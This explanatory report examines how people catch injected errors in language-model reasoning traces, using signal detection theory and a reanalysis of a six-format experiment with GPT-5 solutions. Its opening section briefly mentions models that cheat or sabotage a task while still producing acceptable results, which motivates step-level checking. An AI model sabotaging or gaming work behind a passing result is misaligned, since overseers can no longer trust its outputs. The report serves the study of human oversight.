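# How well people find injected errors in chain-of-thought reasoning: false alarms and locating the wrong step

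## What it means to find an error in a chain of thought

A chain-of-thought trace, or trace for short, is the written series of reasoning steps that a language model shows with its answer. Each step is usually a sentence or a single calculation. Models write out steps mainly because doing so improves their answers, but a person can also read and check them. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, had in mind students and teachers who work from a model's mathematics solutions and need to notice when a step is wrong. Checking the steps also matters for safety. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Answer Is Not the Argument* that a model that cheats at a task or sabotages it can still produce an acceptable result. Someone who checks only the result will then miss the cheating or sabotage.

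### A worked example

The problem below resembles those in GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems that many experiments on error-finding draw on.

*A school buys 6 boxes of pencils, with 14 pencils in each box. The office keeps 24 pencils, and the school shares the rest equally among 4 classes. How many pencils does each class get?*

1. There are 6 boxes, and each box holds 14 pencils.
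2. 6 × 14 = 84, so the school has 84 pencils.
3. 84 − 24 = 60, so 60 pencils remain for the classes.
4. 60 ÷ 4 = 15, so each class gets 15 pencils.

A clean trace has no known error in its steps, while an errored trace has at least one. An error may be natural, meaning the model made it while producing the trace, or injected, meaning researchers put it in at a known step. Injecting an error lets researchers know its location before anyone reads the trace.

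Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, injected incorrect calculations and incorrect premises. They define an incorrect premise as a fact or assumption that contradicts the problem or an earlier step. The pencil trace can contain either error. For the incorrect calculation, step 2 becomes 6 × 14 = 64, the result of forgetting to carry the 2. For the incorrect premise, step 1 is changed to 16 pencils per box. Whoever injects the error must then decide what to do with the later steps. The table shows both choices, with the injected error in bold.

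| Step | Calculation error, later steps recomputed | Calculation error, later steps unchanged | False premise, later steps recomputed | False premise, later steps unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 boxes of 14 | 6 boxes of 14 | **6 boxes of 16** | **6 boxes of 16** |
| 2 | **6 × 14 = 64** | **6 × 14 = 64** | 6 × 16 = 96 | 6 × 14 = 84 |
| 3 | 64 − 24 = 40 | 84 − 24 = 60 | 96 − 24 = 72 | 84 − 24 = 60 |
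| 4 | 40 ÷ 4 = 10 | 60 ÷ 4 = 15 | 72 ÷ 4 = 18 | 60 ÷ 4 = 15 |

If the researchers recompute the steps after the error, the final answer is wrong. A reader who solves the problem independently and gets 15 can tell that there is an error without reading the steps, but not where it is. The steps are consistent with one another, so comparing them doesn't reveal the error. To find the calculation error, the reader has to multiply 6 by 14. To find the false premise, the reader has to reread the problem, because every equation in that version is true.

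If the researchers leave the later steps unchanged, the final answer is still 15, so comparing answers doesn't reveal the error. But step 2 now ends with 64 pencils and step 3 begins with 84, a contradiction that a reader can see without doing any arithmetic. The same error at the same step can therefore be easy to find by one method and impossible to find by another.

Published experiments differ on whether the steps after an injected error are recomputed to follow from it. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) alters a value in a correct GSM8K solution and carries the new value through to a wrong final answer. The error-injection prompt in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) is less clear. It includes an instruction to keep all other steps identical, but in its example two oranges at $3 each cost $5 and the total uses the wrong figure.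 *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026), which used language models as the judges, deliberately edits traces so that the answer no longer follows from the steps. One edit deletes the last quarter of the reasoning and puts the correct answer back at the end. Another replaces the value of the correct answer, wherever it occurs in the reasoning, with the same wrong number, so step 4 of the pencil trace might read 60 ÷ 4 = 17. Lim and colleagues checked by hand that each of their altered traces contained exactly one intended error, but they do not state whether they recomputed the steps after it.

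### Right answers from faulty steps, wrong answers from sound ones

Models produce both mismatches unprompted. For example, a model might write 6 × 14 = 80 and then 80 − 24 = 60. Both equations are false, but the errors cancel, so the final answer of 15 pencils per class is still correct.

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) sorted cases where a small model reached the right answer through faulty reasoning into six types. In one type, the mistake doesn't affect the final answer. For example, the model finds x = −5 instead of x = 5, but the question asks for the absolute value. Another type is numerical coincidence, such as cancelling the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4. In the type that gave the paper its title, the derivation breaks down and the correct result then appears without support.

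How often a solution with a correct final answer contains a faulty step depends heavily on the difficulty of the problem. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had mathematicians examine solutions by open models of that time. Among solutions with a correct final answer, 3.5% contained a faulty step on GSM8K and 51.8% did on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems. Among 996 right-answer traces in *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026), 66 scored low on the quality of their steps. Yeadon and colleagues tested three frontier models of 2026 on hard physics questions and found an error in 24 of the 154 traces that ended correctly. Most of those errors did not undermine the conclusion. Some were in a line of thought that the model abandoned or repaired, and others involved side claims or small numerical slips. Only two of the 24 traces lacked a valid argument for their answer.

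Nearly all the traces in a dataset can contain a mistake, including most of those that reach the correct answer. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) collected 300 traces on logical deduction puzzles from PaLM 2, a Google model from the same year. Annotators found a mistake in 294 of them, but only 255 had a wrong answer, so at least 39 of the 45 traces with correct answers contained a mistake.

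The opposite mismatch is the recomputed false premise in the table, which has three true equations and a wrong answer. This mismatch appears to be common. In *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026), only 32.9% of the traces that failed at the first attempt contained a false equation. In the other 67.1%, every equation was true, so checking the arithmetic would not reveal the error. Often the model had misread the question, or had chosen a wrong plan and carried it out correctly. One trace multiplied 16 eggs by the 3 eaten at breakfast, which the problem never called for, but did all the arithmetic correctly.

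Checking a trace also reveals little about how the model reached its answer, because the trace need not record that process. Lim and colleagues say they do not treat traces as faithful records of internal computation. When Mang and colleagues made their model answer without any written reasoning, the correct answer was among its 64 most likely candidates for 33% to 73% of the problems, depending on the benchmark. A model might likewise have had 15 among its likely answers before it wrote the first line about pencils. A reader who finds the four steps sound has learned that they support the answer 15, but has learned little about where the model got it.

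### Which step counts as wrong

In the first faulty version of the table, step 3 reads 64 − 24 = 40. The subtraction is correct but gives the wrong number of pencils, so it is unclear whether step 3 counts as an error. Zheng and colleagues describe the same difficulty with a solution that computes x = 2 where x should be 3, since the later algebra may be valid but use the wrong value. They therefore had their experts mark only the earliest error, as most researchers do. The first-error step is the earliest step that makes a false claim or an invalid inference. For the calculation error it is step 2, whether or not anyone recomputes the later steps, and for the false premise it is step 1.

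Yeadon and colleagues do not count trying an approach and dropping it as an error, but they do count a false claim made along the way, even if the model later abandons the approach. They record the first false step rather than the step most responsible for the final answer, because identifying the latter would need a second, less reliable judgement. Zheng and colleagues count a missing justification as an error if it affects the validity of the solution, whereas Yeadon and colleagues do not mark a plausible claim as false merely because its support is incomplete.

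Injecting an error mostly settles in advance which step is wrong, because the researchers chose it. With natural errors, even expert labellers often disagree over which step is first wrong. Some cases remain hard with injected errors. If the steps after the error are left unchanged, a reader may name step 3, where 84 pencils appear after the previous step ended in 64. That reader has noticed a real inconsistency but will be marked as naming the wrong step.

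### The reader's two judgements

A reader of a trace decides whether it contains an error and, if so, where. In *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested language models on these tasks separately, using solutions that each contained one injected error. On the GSM8K items, GPT-3.5 noticed an error in 54.7% of the solutions and named the right step in 14.7%. For GPT-4, the figures were 93.0% and 84.3%. Both models are old, and people may perform differently, but GPT-3.5's results show that success at detecting errors can be a very poor guide to success at locating them.

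A flag is a reader's judgement that a trace contains an error. The possible outcomes, for the clean pencil trace and for a version with its error at step 2, are these:

| Reader's answer | Clean trace | Error at step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| "No error" | Correct pass | Miss |
| "Step 2" | False alarm | Hit, at the right step |
| "Step 1", "Step 3" or "Step 4" | False alarm | Hit, at the wrong step |
| "Cannot tell" | Depends on the scoring rule | Depends on the scoring rule |

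A reader who scores a hit but points to the wrong step may have missed the actual error. For example, they may have overlooked a mistake in a multiplication and objected to a correct division. That objection would be a false alarm on a trace without errors, and it counts as a hit only because this trace has an error at another step.

Researchers need a rule for scoring "cannot tell" answers, because they can count them as a flag, a pass or no answer. Lim and colleagues let readers choose "No error", a step from a list, or "I cannot determine", and counted the last as a flag, so an unsure reader scored a false alarm on a clean trace and a hit on one with an error. Zhou and colleagues offered only "correct" and "incorrect", and asked readers who chose "incorrect" which step was wrong.

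### Two localization figures from the same answers

Four rates summarize these outcomes:

- The hit rate is the share of errored traces that readers flag. Some papers call it sensitivity or recall.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of clean traces that readers flag.
- Conditional localization is the share of right steps among errored traces for which the reader named a step.
- Overall localization is the share of all errored traces that readers flagged at the right step.

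The last two differ only in their denominators, but their values can be very far apart. In an invented example, a group of readers sees 100 traces with an error and 100 clean ones. On the traces with an error, they name the right step 36 times and a wrong step 4 times, answer "cannot tell" 10 times and answer "no error" 50 times. On the clean traces, they name a step 5 times, answer "cannot tell" 3 times and answer "no error" 92 times.

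If "cannot tell" counts as a flag, the hit rate is (36 + 4 + 10) / 100 = 50%, and the false-alarm rate is (5 + 3) / 100 = 8%. Otherwise, the rates are 40% and 5%. Conditional localization is 36 / (36 + 4) = 90%, and overall localization is 36 / 100 = 36%.

Both localization figures are valid. The 90% is how often readers name the right step when they flag a trace that does contain an error, so it suits someone deciding whether to trust the step number on such a flag. The 36% is better for estimating how many errors get through, because it also counts the errors readers never noticed as failures.

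The two measures can rank groups of readers differently. Suppose a second group names the right step 72 times, names a wrong step 24 times and misses 4 errors. Its conditional localization is 72 / 96 = 75%, lower than the first group's 90%, although it located twice as many errors. Lim and colleagues report the conditional measure and Yeadon and colleagues report the overall one, so their percentages are not comparable until they are converted to the same measure. Yeadon and colleagues also divide the failures into flags placed before the first error, flags placed after it, and misses.

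### Why accuracy alone misleads

Accuracy here means the share of all traces, with or without an error, that a reader judges correctly. It depends on prevalence, the share of those traces that contain an error, which is far above half in many experiments.

Zhou and colleagues showed each participant ten solutions, nine of which contained an error. A participant who pressed "incorrect" every time, without reading, would have scored 90%. The actual participants averaged between 73.5% and 85.6%, depending on how the interface displayed the steps. They also had to find the wrong step, so their answers contain information that accuracy alone doesn't capture.

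If 90 pencil traces contain an error and 10 don't, a careful reader who catches 72 of the errors and raises no false alarms scores 82%, while a reader who flags every trace scores 90%. Tyen and colleagues had a similar problem when they tested language models as readers, because most traces in their sample also contained errors. Asking a model about each step in turn appeared to improve its overall score, but its accuracy on mistake-free traces fell.

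The hit rate alone is misleading even with a more even mix of errored and clean traces. Just under half of the traces that Yeadon and colleagues used were errored. One of the eight models they tested flagged 94.5% of all traces, which gave it a hit rate of 97.2%, but it passed only 7.8% of the clean ones. Their main detection measure, balanced accuracy, is the average of the hit rate and the share of clean traces passed. This model's balanced accuracy was 0.525, where chance is 0.5. Zheng and colleagues also score errored and correct solutions separately before combining the two figures.

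Researchers can use hit and false-alarm rates together to separate a reader's discriminability from their criterion. Discriminability is how well the reader tells traces with errors from clean ones, and the criterion is how much evidence of an error the reader needs before flagging a trace.

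## A model of how false alarms, misses and localization depend on one another

Signal detection theory is a mathematical account of how people decide whether something is present when the evidence is uncertain, as when a radiologist looks for a tumour in a grainy X-ray. It links the hit rate to the false-alarm rate, so with a few assumptions about a reader, we can calculate how both would change if the reader grew more suspicious or had a longer trace to check. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed using the theory to study how well people catch the errors of AI systems. They use "sensitivity" to mean discriminability, not the hit rate.

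### Evidence, d' and the criterion

After finishing the pencil trace, a reader has some sense of how likely it is to contain an error. The theory represents that sense as a single number, the strength of the evidence. The number varies even among clean traces, because a step may be awkwardly worded or the reader may make a multiplication mistake of their own. Traces with errors tend to give stronger evidence, though a reader who skims over the error may notice nothing odd.

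In the simplest version, the evidence from clean traces follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The evidence from errored traces has the same distribution but with a higher mean, and d' is the distance between the two means. The reader flags a trace when its evidence exceeds a cutoff, k. The two curves coincide when d' is 0, so the reader can only guess, and they barely overlap when d' is 3.

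Two functions turn these curves into percentages. Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below x, and z is its inverse, so Φ(1) = 0.84 and z(0.84) = 1. A clean trace escapes a flag with probability Φ(k). The false-alarm rate F is therefore 1 − Φ(k), which means that k = −z(F). The hit rate H is the share of the errored curve above k, which is Φ(d' − k), so z(H) = d' − k. Putting the two together gives

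d' = z(H) − z(F)

The usual measure of the criterion, c, is the distance of the cutoff from the midpoint between the two curves. That is k − d'/2, or

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

When someone is looking for errors in a trace, a positive c means that they are reluctant to flag, and a negative c means that they flag readily. The sign depends on which response the researchers treat as "yes". In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), that response is accepting an AI system's advice, so a negative c there means that the person readily trusts the advice.

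The invented readers in the previous section had a hit rate of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 8% when "cannot tell" counted as a flag. Since z(0.50) = 0 and z(0.08) = −1.41, their d' is 1.41 and their c is 0.70. When "cannot tell" did not count, the rates were 40% and 5%, which give a d' of 1.39 and a c of 0.95. Not counting "cannot tell" as a flag raised the criterion, c, but barely changed d'. The model that flagged nearly every trace in the tests by Yeadon and colleagues had a d' of about 0.5 and a c of about −1.7.

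### Trading misses for false alarms

The table shows one reader, with a d' of 2, at four different cutoffs.

| Cutoff k | Criterion c | Hits | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 93.3% | 6.7% | 30.9% |
| 1.0 | 0 | 84.1% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 69.1% | 30.9% | 6.7% |
| 2.0 | 1.0 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 2.3% |

The reader is equally good at telling errored traces from clean ones in every row. With a lower cutoff, the reader catches more errors but also flags more clean traces. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for all possible cutoffs, and a reader who changes only their cutoff moves along one curve.

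If half the traces contain an error, a reader with a cutoff of 0.5 and a reader with a cutoff of 1.5 both judge 81.2% of the traces correctly, but the first reader's mistakes are mostly false alarms and the second's are mostly misses. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that equal performance can conceal different thresholds in decisions that people make with AI assistance. Any attempt to make readers more careful, such as warning them that traces often contain mistakes, could raise the hit rate just by lowering the cutoff. Only the false-alarm rate would show whether readers had become better at the task.

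*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with language models as the readers. Five models judged restaurant recommendations, each of which either met all of a user's requirements or violated one. The models could always see the review that revealed the violation. The researchers varied only the labels on the reviews and the account of checking that came with each recommendation, which ranged from none to a detailed account that falsely said the violated requirement had been verified. Across the five models, the hit rate stayed between 99.3% and 100%. In the most susceptible model, the false-alarm rate rose from 58% to 96% as the accounts grew more detailed, while the rates for two Anthropic models barely changed.

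Chen and colleagues attribute the rise in false alarms to a shift in the criterion. A lower criterion normally raises the hit rate too, but here the hit rate was already near its ceiling, so a harder task would have separated the criterion from d' more cleanly. When the reviews did not name the restaurant, that omission was the stated reason for about 60% of the false alarms. Labelling the reviews with the restaurant's name eliminated that reason and many of the false alarms, though the susceptible models still rejected some correct recommendations.

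### Checking several steps

A single number for the whole trace doesn't show where the error is. Radiology has the same problem, because an observer can correctly call an X-ray abnormal while pointing at healthy tissue. *Visual detection and localization of radiographic images* (Starr, Metz and colleagues, 1975) describes a model that uses an observer's ordinary ROC curve to predict how often they will both detect and locate a target. *Detection of noisy visual targets* (Swensson and Judy, 1981) describes a version for a target that may appear in any of several places. This section treats the steps of a trace as those places.

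Each of the m steps gives the reader some evidence of an error. The strength of this evidence follows a standard normal distribution for a sound step, and the same distribution shifted to a mean of d for the step with the error. If the strongest evidence exceeds k, the reader flags the trace and names the step that gave it. The model assumes that the evidence varies independently across steps, so the probabilities can be multiplied.

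A clean trace passes only if all m steps stay below the cutoff. Each does so with probability Φ(k), so

false alarms = 1 − Φ(k)^m

The reader misses an error only if the m − 1 sound steps stay below the cutoff and the errored step does too:

misses = Φ(k)^(m − 1) × Φ(k − d)

To name the right step, the reader needs the errored step to exceed the cutoff and also to beat every sound step. Suppose its evidence has some value x above k. The height of the errored step's curve at x is φ(x − d), where φ is the standard bell curve itself, and the chance that all the sound steps fall below x is Φ(x)^(m − 1). Adding up over all values of x from k upwards gives

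overall localization = ∫ φ(x − d) Φ(x)^(m − 1) dx, from x = k to infinity

With k = 2 and d = 3, the results are as follows. The last two columns follow from the others.

| Steps | False alarms | Hits | Overall localization | Conditional localization | d' for the whole trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 100% | 3.00 |
| 4 | 8.8% | 85.2% | 83.4% | 97.8% | 2.40 |
| 10 | 20.6% | 87.1% | 81.9% | 94.0% | 1.95 |
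| 20 | 36.9% | 89.8% | 79.6% | 88.7% | 1.60 |

The reader examines each step equally well in every row. But a 20-step trace gives them 20 chances to mistake a sound step for a faulty one, so false alarms are about four times as common as in four-step traces. The hit rate also rises, because the reader sometimes flags an errored trace after mistaking a sound step for a faulty one. The reader flags the wrong step in 10.1% of errored 20-step traces, compared with 1.8% of errored four-step traces. Overall localization falls because there are more sound steps that can look more faulty than the errored one.

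Readers would therefore appear to do better on longer traces if an experiment reported only hit rates, but worse if it reported d' for the whole trace. The criterion for the whole trace would also appear to drop, from 0.15 with four steps to −0.47 with 20, although the cutoff for each step stays at 2. Comparisons of readers' skill across traces of different lengths need to account for the number of steps.

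A reader could also respond to a longer trace by demanding more evidence. To hold false alarms at 8.8% over 20 steps, the reader would have to raise the cutoff from 2 to about 2.6. Hits would then fall to 68.3% and overall localization to 64.3%. The d' for the whole trace would be 1.83 instead of 1.60, so with several steps even d' depends somewhat on the cutoff.

Swensson and Judy tested their model on people who looked for a dark spot on a noisy image. They measured each observer's d' when the spot could be in only one known position, and used it to predict how often that observer would point to the right position when there were more. For the five observers who did the task with two, four and eight positions, the averages were:

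| Possible positions | Predicted correct | Observed correct |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87.8% | 89.5% |
| 4 | 74.2% | 75.3% |
| 8 | 60.5% | 52.6% |

With eight positions, the difference between prediction and observation was too large to be explained by chance. The study's measure counts correct positions on every image with a spot, whether or not the observer thought a spot was present, so the percentages are not directly comparable with overall localization. They still support the prediction that a target is harder to locate when there are more possible positions. The model may overestimate how well people locate the target when there are many positions.

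### Where reasoning steps break the assumptions

*Unified measurement of observer performance in detecting and localizing target objects* (Swensson, 1996) states the assumptions of this kind of model, including that a target does not change how suspicious anything else looks. In a reasoning trace, however, an error often changes how suspicious other steps look, such as when a calculation error at step 2 of the pencil trace makes an unchanged step 3 look wrong too.

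An error that spreads to a later step can be very easy to detect but hard to locate. Suppose that step 3 becomes exactly as suspicious as step 2. With four steps and the same k and d as before, the hit rate rises from 85% to 98%, because the reader has two chances to notice a problem. Overall localization falls from 83% to about 49%, because the reader names step 3 about as often as step 2.

The model also assumes that a flag and a location come from the same evidence. But a reader who notices only that the final answer is wrong may flag the trace with complete confidence and guess at the location. Something similar may happen with X-rays. In *Finding cancer in mammograms*, observers saw images of dense breast tissue for a quarter of a second. When they correctly reported a mass, they indicated the right region only 20.4% of the time, where chance was 9.1%. The study attributes part of the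 difficulty to variation between the images and imprecise responses, which weakens the result as evidence that people can detect a mass without locating it.

The evidence from different steps is also not independent. A reader who finds the subject unfamiliar may doubt every step a little, and one who trusts the model may doubt none. Extra steps then raise the chance of a false alarm by less than they would if the doubts were independent. In the extreme case, where all the random variation is common to every step, the false-alarm rate at a cutoff of 2 stays at 2.3% however long the trace is. The 36.9% rate for 20 steps is therefore closer to an upper limit than a forecast for readers whose doubts tend to rise and fall together.

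Steps also differ in how much checking they need, and d depends on what the reader checks. A reader who checks only the arithmetic has a d of 0 for a false premise in a recomputed trace, so their hit rate on that error is no higher than their false-alarm rate.

A reader who works from the top may also stop at the first step that exceeds the cutoff, without checking whether a later one looks worse. This doesn't affect the hit or false-alarm rate, because one step above the cutoff is enough to flag the trace. But it makes localization depend on the position of the error. In a 20-step trace with k = 2 and d = 3, this reader correctly locates 84% of errors in step 1 but only 54% of errors in step 20. The average over all positions is 68%, versus 79.6% for a reader who compares every step before choosing.

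Other readers stop before the end. *Seeing Beyond Salience and Guidance*, a review of how people search images, cites evidence that people are more likely to abandon a search early when there are more items to look through. Someone who reads only the first 10 of the 20 steps cannot locate an error in the second half. They would still flag about 21% of the traces with an error there, because they wrongly suspected a sound step in the first half.

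### What a flag is worth

Hit and false-alarm rates measure how often readers flag traces that researchers already know to be faulty or sound. Someone who receives a flag needs to know how likely it is that the trace is faulty, which also depends on prevalence, the share of traces that contain an error. The table assumes a reader who judges 1,000 traces with a 90% hit rate and a 10% false-alarm rate.

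| Prevalence | Errored traces flagged | Clean traces flagged | Flags that are right | Passes that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 810 | 10 | 99% | 50% |
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 90% | 90% |
| 5% | 45 | 95 | 32% | 99% |

At 90% prevalence, as in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, almost every flag is right, but half of the traces that the reader passes contain an error. At 5% prevalence, two-thirds of the flags are false, even though the reader's skill is unchanged. Prevalence this low is plausible for easy problems. Zheng and colleagues found errors in 3.5% of GSM8K solutions with correct answers, and at that rate only about a quarter of this reader's flags would be right.

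Flags are less reliable on longer traces. For the reader with k = 2 and d = 3, at 5% prevalence, 34% of flagged four-step traces contain an error. Only 11% of flagged 20-step traces do, and only 10% of the flags on them point to the actual error. Anyone who acts on those flags would spend most of their time rechecking sound reasoning.

### Rare errors and the criterion

A sensible reader would take prevalence into account. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) includes the standard method for finding the best criterion from the prevalence, d' and the costs and benefits of each outcome. The reader should flag a trace when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from an errored trace as from a clean one. If correct judgements carry no cost, and p is the prevalence, then

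β = [(1 − p) / p] × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

For two bell curves of equal width, the corresponding criterion is c = ln(β) / d'. If a reader has a d' of 2 and both mistakes are equally bad, the best c at 50% prevalence is 0, and the reader catches 84% of errors. At 5% prevalence, the best c is 1.47, and the reader catches only 32% of errors but flags fewer than 1% of clean traces. At 90%, it is −1.10, and the reader catches 98% of errors but flags 54% of clean traces.

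A reader who minimizes total mistakes will therefore miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. That policy is dangerous when a miss does more harm than a false alarm. If a miss did 19 times as much harm, the best c at 5% prevalence would return to 0.

Experiments show that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, often in tasks where misses matter. *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) made the effect well known. Observers searched images somewhat like airport luggage scans, and missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one but 30% when only 1% did. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* (Association for Psychological Science) describes an even steeper drop in a screening game where players looked for 78 illegal items. Players spotted items that appeared more than 1% of the time in 92% of cases,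 but items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time in only 27%.

Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, questioned what causes the misses. They asked 20 people to find a tool among other objects. For half of them, the miss rate rose from 10% to 19% to 31% as prevalence fell from 50% to 10% to 2%. The other half could press a key to reverse their previous answer, and their miss rates were 4%, 10% and 10%. Evidently, many of the first group's misses were slips by people who had got used to pressing "absent" and noticed the tool a moment too late. Participants took less than three seconds to respond on average. Someone who spends a minute on a trace has more time to correct such slips, so they probably account for fewer of the errors that trace readers miss.

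Hasty key presses don't fully explain the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites findings of the effect in trained radiologists, airport security officers and drivers looking out for hazards. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) compared searches at 10% and 50% prevalence in 60 people and attributed the misses mainly to wandering attention. A reader's attention could also wander after a long run of clean traces.

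Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, a meta-analysis of 62 comparisons from 29 publications, write that earlier work consistently found a shift in the criterion with little change in d'. Attempts to cure the effect fit that description. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes experiments in which researchers tried slowing people down, pairing them up and several other remedies. Only short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped people find more of the rare targets, and they also increased false alarms.

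People appear to set their criterion by how common they expect targets to be. Caruso and colleagues cite several tasks in which people became reluctant to report rare targets only when they were told after each answer whether it was right. People learn from this feedback that the correct answer is usually "absent". Fleck and Mitroff found the effect without giving feedback, but they displayed the prevalence on screen and warned participants that targets would be rare.

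High prevalence has the opposite effect. People searching for common objects raise more false alarms, according to Scientific American's *Tumors and concealed weapons beware*. Participants who see mostly errored traces, and come to expect them, may therefore catch more errors and flag more clean traces than they would in ordinary use. The studies of rare targets used images, so the size of any such shift for written reasoning is uncertain. An experiment can test for it by showing the same traces at two prevalences.

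## An experiment comparing six reasoning formats

Lim and colleagues tested whether the format of a model's reasoning affects how well people can check it. Fifty university students looked for injected errors in solutions by GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model, and saw the same problem in six formats. Some solutions had no errors, so the experiment also measured false alarms. The paper's appendix gives the raw counts behind the percentages.

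The paper concludes that people prefer formats with more visible structure, such as a plan or a series of subquestions, but are better at checking plain step-by-step reasoning. The counts support only part of this conclusion. Students located errors more often in the plain format than in some of the structured ones, but the difference in false alarms could easily be due to chance.

### The formats

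Each format comes from a published method of prompting a model:

- **Direct answer** (the paper calls it Standard I/O): the prompt contains the question and no request for reasoning.
- **Zero-shot chain of thought:** the prompt adds "Let's think step by step".
- **Self-consistency:** the model solves the problem five times, and the most common answer wins.
- **Plan-and-Solve:** the model writes a plan and then carries it out.
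- **Least-to-Most:** the model splits the problem into at most six subquestions and answers them in order, using its earlier answers.
- **Buffer of Thoughts:** the model retrieves a general template for similar problems and applies it to this one.

On the pencil problem, a Plan-and-Solve trace might begin with a plan to find the total, subtract the office's share and divide by the number of classes. A Least-to-Most trace might start with the question of how many pencils the school has altogether. The zero-shot trace would look much like the four steps in the worked example.

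GPT-5 evidently wrote out some working in the direct-answer traces, even though the prompt didn't ask for it. Students who flagged an error in these traces sometimes named the wrong step, which would be impossible if each trace were a single line.

### Choosing the problems and injecting the errors

The problems came from three benchmarks. GSM8K supplied word problems like the pencil one, and HotPotQA supplied factual questions that require combining information from several passages. BBH (BIG-Bench Hard) has logic and language tasks, and the experiment used the ones on arithmetic expressions, dates, ambiguous pronouns and putting five objects in order.

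Lim and colleagues wanted students to compare layouts rather than right and wrong answers, so they kept a problem only if GPT-5 answered it correctly in all six formats. Of 140 candidates, 27 passed, nine from each benchmark. The traces averaged 3.8 steps. The results therefore concern short solutions to problems that GPT-5 could solve in every format, and people may behave differently with the long traces that models produce on hard problems.

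The error-finding task used nine of the 27 problems, three from each benchmark. For GSM8K and BBH, the researchers injected an error into each of the six versions of every problem. For HotPotQA, they altered only the Least-to-Most and Buffer of Thoughts versions, where they could change a fact in the trace without changing the passages supplied with the question. This produced 42 traces with errors (18 + 18 + 6), each containing one incorrect calculation or premise.

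The paper credits these two error types to *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (Kamoi, Das and colleagues, 2024), but that study uses different, broader categories: faulty reasoning, failure to follow instructions, unfaithfulness to the supplied text and factual mistakes. Kamoi and colleagues also collected only errors that models made themselves, arguing that artificial mistakes cannot show how well a method detects errors in realistic settings.

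The main text refers readers to the appendix for further details of the injection, but the appendix has none, so it is unclear whether the researchers recomputed the steps after each error. Students who named a faulty step also had to say whether the error affected the final answer, and in 148 of 153 cases they said yes. They would be right if the later steps had been recomputed, but someone who finds 6 × 14 = 64 in a trace may say yes simply because such a mistake would normally change the result.

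### What the students did

Lim and colleagues recruited students through announcements in courses that the principal investigator taught at Oregon State University. Students had to be at least 18 and comfortable reading English. Of the 64 who started, 51 finished, but one finished too late to be included.

A website assigned each student to one benchmark and presented three problems from it, one with questions about the structure of the reasoning, one with the error-finding task, and one with questions about trust. For the error-finding task, the student saw one problem in all six formats, in random order. Some of the traces had an injected error and the rest were unaltered. The student chose the step most likely to be wrong, "No error" or "I cannot determine". Students who chose a step then classified the error.

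A trial is one student's judgement of one trace. Each format had 50 trials except self-consistency, which had 150 because students responded to the sampled solutions separately. The table's counts for each format come from the appendix. Overall localization, d' and the bottom row were calculated from those counts for this report.

| Format | Errored trials flagged | Clean trials flagged | Right step, if a step was named | Overall localization | d' |
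|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 25/26 (96.2%) | 3/24 (12.5%) | 15/25 (60.0%) | 57.7% | 2.9 |
| Zero-shot chain of thought | 22/24 (91.7%) | 2/26 (7.7%) | 21/22 (95.5%) | 87.5% | 2.8 |
| Self-consistency | 43/46 (93.5%) | 13/104 (12.5%) | 30/41 (73.2%) | 65.2% | 2.7 |
| Plan-and-Solve | 23/24 (95.8%) | 5/26 (19.2%) | 12/21 (57.1%) | 50.0% | 2.6 |
| Least-to-Most | 24/26 (92.3%) | 5/24 (20.8%) | 19/21 (90.5%) | 73.1% | 2.2 |
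| Buffer of Thoughts | 26/27 (96.3%) | 4/23 (17.4%) | 12/23 (52.2%) | 44.4% | 2.7 |
| All formats | 163/173 (94.2%) | 32/227 (14.1%) | 109/153 (71.2%) | 63.0% | 2.6 |

Students missed 10 of the 173 traces with errors and flagged about one in seven clean traces. The pooled criterion is about −0.25, so they were somewhat biased toward flagging. More than a third of the trials used self-consistency, but excluding them changes the results little: the hit rate stays at 94%, the false-alarm rate becomes 15%, and overall localization becomes 62%.

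In the other five formats, 127 of the 250 trials had an error in the trace, so a student who flagged everything would have been right only about half the time. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, nine in ten traces had an error, so flagging everything would usually have been right.

The hit rate falls to 88% if "I cannot determine" doesn't count as a flag. The appendix lists 163 flags on errored traces, but students named a step in only 153 of them, so the other ten came from students who couldn't decide. For clean traces, the paper doesn't separate "I cannot determine" answers from false alarms in which students named a step, so the share of clean traces with a wrongly named step could be anywhere up to 14%.

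A few of the 32 false alarms might also have been responses to real errors. Lim and colleagues checked the altered traces by hand, but they describe checking only the final answer in the unaltered ones. A solution with a correct answer can still contain a faulty step, and a student who spotted one would have been counted as raising a false alarm. GPT-5 probably made few such mistakes on problems this short.

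### Why students noticed more errors than they located

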